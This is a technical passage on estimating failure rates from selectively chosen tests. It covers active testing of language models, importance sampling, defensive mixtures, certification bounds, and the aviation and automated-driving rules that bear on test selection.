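When testing a language model, it is often easy to collect thousands of answers, but a person may have to judge each one. In active testing, the tester chooses which answers to judge and uses them to estimate the model's average error over the whole collection. As in importance sampling, the tester draws answers with unequal probabilities, favouring those where a surrogate predicts that the model will do badly, and reweights the results.

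Unlike in most trials on real systems, researchers can score active testing properly. They can take a dataset that already has labels, hide the labels, and compare the method's estimate with the true average.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) compares active testing with uniform random selection on four datasets. The models under test had 7 or 70 billion parameters and were prompted with or without a few worked examples. The surrogates were also language models of these two sizes, and they learned the task only from examples in their prompts. Across all settings and budgets of up to 400 labels, error was typically 32% lower with active testing than with random selection. Active testing did better in the vast majority of settings.

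This reduces the number of labels needed by about a third if the measure is squared error, and by about half if it is unsquared error. Squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, while unsquared error falls in inverse proportion to its square root.

The surrogates stayed fixed, so labels collected during testing didn't change which items had priority. The gain therefore came from information the surrogates already contained before testing. Fixed surrogates also save computing time, and if they are small, the tester doesn't need a second model as large as the one under test.

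#### Dividing the labels between easy and hard questions

*Neyman allocation* is an older statistical method that shows where such a gain can come from. The tester divides the items into groups and allocates labels to each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions. On 8,000 of them it gives the same answer every time the tester asks, and 98% of these answers are right. On the other 2,000 its answers vary, and half are right. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.5, so Neyman allocation assigns 106 of 200 labels to the consistent group and 94 to the other.

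With 200 questions chosen uniformly at random, the estimated accuracy has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Dividing the questions into two groups and splitting the labels 160 to 40, in proportion to the groups' sizes, reduces it to 1.8 points. Neyman allocation reduces it to 1.5 points, and random selection would need about 456 labels to match that. More than half of the total improvement comes from dividing the questions into groups.

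A tester can't calculate the right split in advance, because the standard deviations depend on the missing labels. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) replaces the standard deviations with semantic entropy. To calculate it, a tester collects several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy of the groups. The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing.

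This method had a lower error than uniform sampling on several benchmarks, including some with images, and for both Qwen and GPT models. Its error was also close to that of a split based on the true standard deviations, so a better measure of uncertainty could have reduced it only slightly on those benchmarks.

Semantic entropy reduces the number of labels needed, but it requires the model to answer each question several times. With 10,000 questions and ten answers each, the model has to produce 100,000 answers before labeling begins. This is worthwhile if an expert has to judge every answer, but not if each answer takes a lot of computation, as when a model works on a software task for hours.

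#### Confident mistakes

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose the tester in the example expects 99.9% of the consistent answers to be right, but only 90% are. Neyman allocation would assign only 40 of the 200 labels to that group, and active testing would have a standard error of 3.9 points, worse than the 2.7 points for uniform random selection.

The estimate would still be right on average, because every group gets some labels and the weights account for the uneven split. In this respect active testing is safer than AK-MCS, which may never test a region that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe. A bad surrogate makes active testing less precise, but the loss of precision can show in the spread of the labelled results if each group has enough labels.

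These savings apply to average accuracy and may not carry over to rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions, a set of 10,000 will contain about one such question. Testers who label only 400 will probably miss it unless the surrogate selects it, and semantic entropy won't flag it if the model gives the dangerous answer consistently.

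## From selected tests to a safety certificate

Active testing of language models can correct for its uneven choice of questions because it records how likely each question was to be chosen. Most rules for choosing runs on an engineered system select the input with the best score, so they provide no such probability. This is a problem when the tester has to tell a regulator how often the system fails, but not when the tester is looking for failures to fix.

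### The failure rate among selected tests

Suppose 99% of approaches to the runway are ordinary, and the detector misses the runway on 0.5% of them. The other 1% are steep, and it misses the runway on 20% of those. The failure probability is 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.695%.

A guided rule selects 800 steep approaches and 200 ordinary ones. The detector misses on 160 of the steep approaches and 1 of the ordinary ones, so 16.1% of the tests fail, which is 23 times the failure probability. The gap is far bigger in real studies. On the ellipse problem of Moss and colleagues, 59% of the guided runs failed, while the system's failure probability was about 1 in 23 million.

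The raw rate can also be too low. If the steep approaches never failed, the same 1,000 tests would contain one miss, a rate of 0.1%, but the true failure probability would be 0.495%, about five times as high.

The tester can fix both estimates by weighting each region's failure rate by how often the region occurs. In the first case this gives 0.99 × 1/200 + 0.01 × 160/800, or 0.695% again. But this works only if the tester drew the approaches within each region at random from the operating distribution. A rule that picks the steep approaches closest to the failure boundary also biases the estimated failure rate for steep approaches.

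### Counting predicted failures

AK-MCS and the deterministic version of Bayesian safety validation count the failures that the surrogate predicts across a large sample or grid, instead of using the raw failure rate among the selected runs. The uneven choice of runs then does not directly bias the estimate, but any error in the surrogate carries over into it.

Suppose the detector fails on every approach steeper than 4 degrees, and the surrogate puts the boundary at 4.1 degrees. If glide angle follows the usual bell curve, 2.28% of approaches are steeper than 4 degrees and 1.39% are steeper than 4.1. The surrogate's estimate of the failure rate is therefore 39% too low.

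Making more predictions with the surrogate doesn't reveal its error. The grid that Moss and colleagues used has 250,000 points, and one with 250 million would also give 1.39%. A random pool of a million inputs would give 1.39% with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points, but that standard error measures only how well the pool represents the operating distribution. To learn anything about the surrogate's error, the tester needs either more runs of the real system or an assumption about how the system behaves.

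### Importance weights

Importance sampling uses only real test results. The tester draws each input from a sampling distribution q instead of the operating distribution p, and weights each result by p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the total number of runs. An input that is ten times as likely under q as in operation counts for a tenth as much, so the estimate is right on average.

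In the two-region example, ordinary approaches make up 99% of operation and 20% of the tests, so each of those tests has a weight of 4.95. Steep approaches make up 1% of operation and 80% of the tests, so each of those tests has a weight of 0.0125. The estimate is (1 × 4.95 + 160 × 0.0125)/1,000, or 0.695%.

A weighted estimate works only if the tester draws inputs at random. A rule that always takes the input with the smallest U or the highest entropy gives that input probability 1 and every other input probability 0, and no weight can correct for inputs that could never be selected. Moss and colleagues therefore draw their inputs at random when they want a weighted estimate.

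An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise. The weighted estimate above has a standard error of 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.26 for 1,000 random tests. Nearly three-quarters of the estimate comes from the single miss on an ordinary approach, and another 200 ordinary approaches could easily produce none or three. The most precise split would put only about 6% of the tests on steep approaches, with a standard error of 0.23 points. The guided tests found 160 misses for the engineers to study, but they gave a less precise estimate of the failure probability than random tests.

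The best sampling distribution contains only failing inputs, each in proportion to how often it occurs in operation. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* shows that every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. In practice, the tester has to approximate this distribution with a surrogate.

Testers usually fit the surrogate to one batch of runs, then draw a second batch from a distribution based on it and use only the second batch for the estimate. To avoid wasting the first batch, the paper proposes updating the surrogate and the sampling distribution together, so that every run counts towards the estimate. Each run's weight is the operating density divided by the average of all the sampling distributions used so far, which keeps any one weight from becoming very large.

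The wasteful version has an advantage for certification because its second-stage runs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, as most simple confidence bounds require. When each distribution depends on earlier results, the runs are no longer independent. Averaging over all the distributions also makes an early run's weight depend on distributions that its own result helped shape, which can introduce a small bias.

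### Keeping the weights bounded

A confident but wrong surrogate can ruin a weighted estimate. Suppose the surrogate predicts that only steep approaches fail, and the tester draws 99.9% of the tests from them. In 1,000 tests there will be about one ordinary approach, with a weight of 990, and it will probably pass. About 199 times in 200, the estimated failure rate will be near 0.2%, less than a third of the true value. Otherwise it will be above 99%. The average over many repetitions is exactly right, but a tester who does the analysis once will probably underestimate the failure rate.

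A defensive mixture prevents this. The tester draws a share α of the tests from the surrogate's distribution and the rest from the operating distribution. Every input's sampling density is then at least 1 − α times its operating density, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α = 0.5.

In the example, a half-and-half mixture would include about 496 ordinary approaches, with two or three misses among them. The standard error would be 0.31 percentage points, a little worse than with random sampling, which is reasonable for a surrogate this bad. In general, when failures are rare, the standard error is at most about √(1/(1 − α)) times that of random sampling, however wrong the surrogate is. For α = 0.5, it is at most about 41% larger.

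The protection makes testing less efficient when the surrogate is good, because a share 1 − α of the tests goes to approaches that will almost all pass. When the surrogate misses a rare type of failure, a mixture finds it no faster than random sampling would.

Bounded weights don't guarantee a sensible confidence interval. Moss and colleagues calculate a 99% interval from the spread of the weighted results around the estimate. If no run fails, the estimate and the spread are both zero, so the interval contains only zero. A certificate needs an upper bound that stays above zero in that case, as the binomial bound does.

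### Corrections for a fixed pool

Often the tester picks from a fixed pool and never runs the same input twice. The ordinary weights need adjusting, because each draw leaves fewer inputs to choose from. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth worked out how in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021), and active testing uses their result. For a pool of N inputs, of which the tester runs M, the result of draw number m gets the weight

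v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the tester drew that input from those remaining. The estimate is the average of the weighted results.

If every remaining input was equally likely to be drawn, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. If a tester draws 400 inputs from a pool of 10,000, an input that was five times as likely to be drawn as under uniform selection gets a weight of 0.23 if it came first and 0.20 if it came last. The larger the share of the pool that is tested, the closer the weights move towards 1, and a tester who runs the whole pool gets the plain average, which is exact. Ordinary importance weights don't move towards 1 in this way.

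The correction applies to the estimate and not necessarily to fitting the surrogate. Farquhar and colleagues found that the bias from active selection can help when training a large neural network on little data, because it partly cancels the bias from overfitting.

A second method uses the surrogate's predictions in the estimate and corrects them with real runs. In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès start from a random sample of inputs and run each one with a probability π that is higher where the prediction is less certain. Every sampled input contributes its prediction, f, to the estimate. If the input is run and gives a result y, it also contributes a correction, (y − f)/π. On average, these corrections cancel the surrogate's errors, however bad the surrogate is.

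Suppose the sample has 10,000 approaches and the surrogate predicts 50 misses. Its predictions are uncertain for 600 approaches, and the tester runs each of these with a probability of 1/2. The tester runs each of the other 9,400 with a probability of 1/47, which gives about 200 runs. Among the uncertain approaches, the runs reveal 10 misses that the surrogate did not predict and 5 false alarms. Each counts double, so the misses add 20 to the predicted total and the false alarms subtract 10. Among the other approaches, the runs reveal one unpredicted miss, which counts 47 times. The corrected total is 50 + 20 − 10 + 47 = 107 misses, an estimated failure probability of 1.07%.

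Zrnic and Candès use a normal approximation for the confidence interval. Here that gives roughly 0.1% to 2.0%, a wide interval that reflects how much the estimate depends on a single run. But if there are 47 misses among the approaches where the surrogate is confident, there is a 36% chance that the tester runs none of them. The estimate would then be 0.60%, with an interval of about 0.41% to 0.79%, and the true value would lie well outside it. The normal approximation is reliable when many runs contribute to the correction. It is least reliable for rare failures that the surrogate confidently predicts as passes, which are the ones a certificate has to rule out.

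### A separate random sample

The simplest method is also the easiest to defend. The tester uses guided runs to find failures and improve the system, then freezes the design, draws a new random sample from the operating distribution and calculates the binomial bound from that sample alone. The bound doesn't depend on the surrogate, so it remains valid however the tester chose the earlier runs, even if they missed a failure region. An upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure probability still requires about 30,000 random runs without a failure. Guided testing doesn't directly reduce that number, but it can raise the chance of passing by exposing faults while the engineers can still fix them.

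*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for certifying that from most states in a safe set, a system with unknown dynamics will probably still be in the set one time step later. The guarantee can be made for any distribution of states, as long as the samples come from that distribution. Inputs that a surrogate has picked near the failure boundary don't meet this condition.

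The other condition is that the error allowance must cover all repeated claims together. Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for using the same allowance at several stages of an analysis, because the chance that at least one stage goes wrong is larger than the allowance for each. The same mistake can occur in certification. Suppose engineers submit five successive versions of a detector, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, and test each on a new sample with a 5% chance of wrongly passing. The chance that at least one passes is 23%. To keep the total at 5%, the tester could allow 1% for each attempt, which raises the number of clean runs required from about 30,000 to 46,000. Testing a repaired version on the old sample would be worse, since the engineers have already fixed the failures found in it.

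Wu and colleagues also warn that a bound for a quantity fixed in advance may not hold for one chosen after looking at the data. A tester makes this mistake by searching the results for an operating zone without failures and then using the same results to certify that zone. The taxiing monitor described earlier, which allows starts only inside a fitted safe region, would need new runs from inside that region before anyone could state a failure probability for it.

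### A bound that combines exploration and random sampling

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, put several of these pieces together. They begin with a set of starting conditions from which a simplified model predicts safe behaviour. The real system may fail from some of them, and the aim is an upper bound on how often. The method goes like this:

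1. Explore the set with a Gaussian process fitted directly to zeros and ones. With probability γ, the next test is a uniformly random point. Otherwise it is the point with the smallest value of |μ − 0.5| − κs, a straddle score for pass/fail data in which κ sets the amount of exploration.
2. Draw the smallest convex shape around all the points where the surrogate predicts failure. This shape may be too large, and it may leave out some real failures.
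3. Build a defensive mixture, with a share α spread evenly over the shape and the rest drawn from the operating distribution.
4. Draw N new inputs from the mixture, run the system on each and weight the results.
5. Calculate the upper bound.

The bound comes from an empirical Bernstein inequality, a general result about averages that takes into account how much the results vary. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure probability is no more than

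Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here Z̄ is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight, 1/(1 − α). (The theorem as printed puts the last term under the square root, but the proof gives this version.) The middle term accounts for ordinary sampling error. The last term accounts for failures too rare to show up in the sample variance, so the bound stays above zero even when no run fails.

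The surrogate affects only the sampling distribution, which the tester fixes before drawing the N inputs. If the surrogate is poor, V is large and the bound is loose but still valid. This is much better than AK-MCS, where a poor surrogate can produce a low estimate that looks precise.

#### The two case studies

The first system is a car with adaptive cruise control, which must brake in time to avoid hitting the car ahead. Dietrich and colleagues calculated the safe set assuming the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that can brake at only 3. The failures lie in a thin strip along the edge of the set. They estimated the true failure probability at 0.00845 from 100 million runs, with starting conditions drawn uniformly at random from the set.

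The gap between their bound and this value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the binomial bound. The choice of α made almost no difference.

However, the faster rate can't last. Dietrich and colleagues attribute it to a variance that approaches zero when the sampling distribution matches the failures exactly, but a defensive mixture always keeps some variance. The last term of the formula is the largest early on, and it always shrinks as 1/N. With α = 0.5, 95% confidence and a perfect failure shape, the middle term would exceed it after about 570,000 runs, and the gap would then shrink as 1/√N too.

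That last term also makes the bound loose when runs are few. Under the same assumptions, it would become tighter than the binomial bound only after about 15,000 runs, or about a month of simulation at three minutes per run. If no run fails, the 95% bound is about 8.6W/N, at least 2.9 times the binomial bound for the same number of runs. So for a slow system that hardly ever fails, the tester would do better with random sampling.

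The second system is a quadrotor, a small four-propeller drone, with 12 input variables. It must be above 0.92 metres after the first second and stay below 1.5 metres until the fifth. Only the height-related variables matter for this requirement, so Dietrich and colleagues built the failure shape in two dimensions. The shape missed some failures, and they set α to only 0.15 to avoid relying on it too heavily.

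After a million runs, with β at one in a million, their bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, compared with a true value of about 0.0137. Both bounds are good enough for nearly any purpose, but a million three-minute runs would take almost six years if done one after another.

The quadrotor bound is also slightly tighter than it should be. With these settings, even a perfect failure shape would give a bound about 0.0002 above the estimate, or close to 0.0139. Rounding and some luck could explain the difference, but an imperfect shape should give a looser bound than a perfect one, so the real gain over the binomial bound may be smaller than it looks.

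### Guaranteed error bounds for a Gaussian process

A tester who can't afford thousands of new runs might try to guarantee the surrogate's accuracy instead. Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, use a theorem that does this. They learn how a system moves from one step to the next, then sort its starting states into those that definitely meet a requirement, those that definitely don't, and those that might. Applied to a safety margin f, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every input satisfies

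|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ (B + R√(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) × s(x)

Extreme noise values must be no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Γ limits how much information n runs could give about the margin, and B limits how complicated the margin is. The tester calculates μ and s with a noise variance of 1 + 2/n, whatever the real noise is.

The theorem covers all inputs at once and, unlike the guarantee for the straddle-like rule, doesn't require the system to be a random draw from the tester's Gaussian process. It comes from work on optimisation, where the method chooses each input after seeing earlier results, so it still holds when tests are selected actively.

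The tester can use the inequality to bound the failure probability without drawing a fresh sample. Any input where μ exceeds the right-hand side must pass, so the failure probability is at most the share of the operating distribution on all the other inputs.

The theorem requires the true margin to belong to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a class of functions built from the kernel. Each function in the class has a norm, a number that grows as the function becomes larger or changes faster than the length scale implies. The guarantee depends on B being at least as large as the true margin's norm.

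Without noise, the error is at most B × s. Take the earlier detector that failed on both steep and shallow approaches. After runs at 1, 3, 5 and 7 degrees, the surrogate predicted a margin of 0.90 at 2 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The detector fails at 2 degrees, but a tester who assumed B = 5 would calculate a margin of at least 0.3 and wrongly conclude that it passes. B = 5 is too small because a margin that falls below zero at 2 degrees has a norm of at least 7.3. With B = 10, the range would be −0.3 to 2.1, and the tester would know to run more tests there.

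The tester could not have determined B from the four results. If no function with a norm of B or less fits the results, B is too small. But test results can never confirm that B is large enough, because the true function could have a narrow dip between the tests, which would raise its norm without changing any result. Skovbekk and colleagues point out that many earlier studies set such constants by rule of thumb, which strictly speaking voids the guarantee.

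Noise makes the bound much wider. For 100 runs, a prior variance of 1, R = 0.5 and δ = 5%, Skovbekk and colleagues' limit on Γ is about 68. With B = 5, the guaranteed range is then μ plus or minus 11 standard deviations, compared with about 2 for a straddle rule.

Some safety margins don't fit the assumption for any value of B. With the squared-exponential kernel, the class contains only very smooth functions, which rules out any function with a kink. A safety margin is often the smallest value over a whole flight, and it can have a kink where the most dangerous moment switches from one part of the flight to another. Skovbekk and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that functions in the class can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. But approximating a kink more closely takes an ever larger B, which weakens the guarantee. A rougher kernel such as a Matérn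 allows kinks but leaves more uncertainty between the runs.

### What aviation authorities ask for

As of late 2026, the main aviation authorities have not publicly accepted, ruled out or required adaptively selected tests. Much of the detail is still in draft.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is furthest along. In November 2025 it published its first proposed rules for AI, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the project base the rules on an existing guidance document, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, and call for generic "acceptable means of compliance", which are ways of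 meeting a rule that the agency has agreed to in advance. These could include a statement about how to select tests.

A detector that lands an aircraft without a pilot probably falls outside these first rules, because EASA puts systems that operate with little or no human intervention in a higher category, Level 3. EASA (2026) addressed Level 3 only in June, in a draft of the next guidance document, and took comments until 12 August.

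Some existing objectives still apply to test selection. He and Schumann list the objectives from EASA's 2021 guidance that apply to their taxiing system. One is to record the input space and the operating parameters that drive the selection of training, validation and test data. Another is to provide "quantifiable generalization guarantees", meaning numerical limits on how much worse the system could perform on new data. A third is to carry out an evaluation on the test data set. An applicant could meet the first with guided tests by keeping a full record of the selection rule, its settings and the order of the runs. The second is harder to meet, because the results of guided tests don't provide such a guarantee without one of the corrections above.

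In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested questions that an authority might ask an applicant. One is how the applicant selected the data sets and whether they are representative. Guided tests are deliberately unrepresentative, so an applicant would have to explain how the weights, or a separate random sample, make the final claim representative. Another question is whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". Guided tests are useful here because a random sample contains few edge cases.

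The same paper has a principle for AI-based tools that could also apply to the surrogate. A tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification (a formal check that it can be trusted) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. If a regulator treated a surrogate as such a tool, using it to propose tests would need little scrutiny, because running each test on the real system checks the prediction, but using it to calculate the failure probability in a certificate would need a lot. EASA doesn't discuss this case, but the distinction fits the statistics well.

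*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA doesn't specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives, and calls how to meet them an open question. Applicants are therefore free to propose guided testing, but they have no assurance that the agency will accept it.

An industry standard could fill the gap. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked on guidelines, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The committee's August 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE also plans to publish supporting information,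 with a target of June 2027, so detailed advice on test selection may be some way off.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan of work, not a set of requirements. It distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, favours starting with lower-risk uses, and leaves much of the detail to industry standards. It doesn't prescribe how to choose test inputs, so for now a US applicant would have to agree on a method with the FAA case by case, as Xwing's use of guided testing alongside the usual procedures suggests.

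### Rules for automated driving

The rules for cars depend less on a single failure probability. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety work as well as physical tests. An independent technical service chooses the parameters of each test, such as speeds and distances, and records them so that others can repeat it. The regulation doesn't require these parameters to be drawn at random from real traffic, so the service could take them from a guided search. Each result would count as a pass or failure in that situation, without weights to correct for how the test was chosen.

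The UN's broader guidelines for validating automated driving combine simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit and monitoring in service. They require evidence that a simulator is credible before its results count. Simulator credibility was also among the main concerns of the practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues.

Two ISO standards also leave some freedom in how tests are chosen. ISO 34502 (2022) sets out how to evaluate automated driving through scenarios, including critical ones that a careful and competent driver could have handled. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any component breaking down, for example when a camera misreads a shadow. It calls for manufacturers to reduce the number of unidentified dangerous situations, and allows a mix of methods that includes boundary-value tests and randomised inputs. Active learning is well suited to finding such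 situations. But manufacturers are also expected to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and if they use a failure rate to do so, the selected tests need the same corrections as they do for an aircraft.
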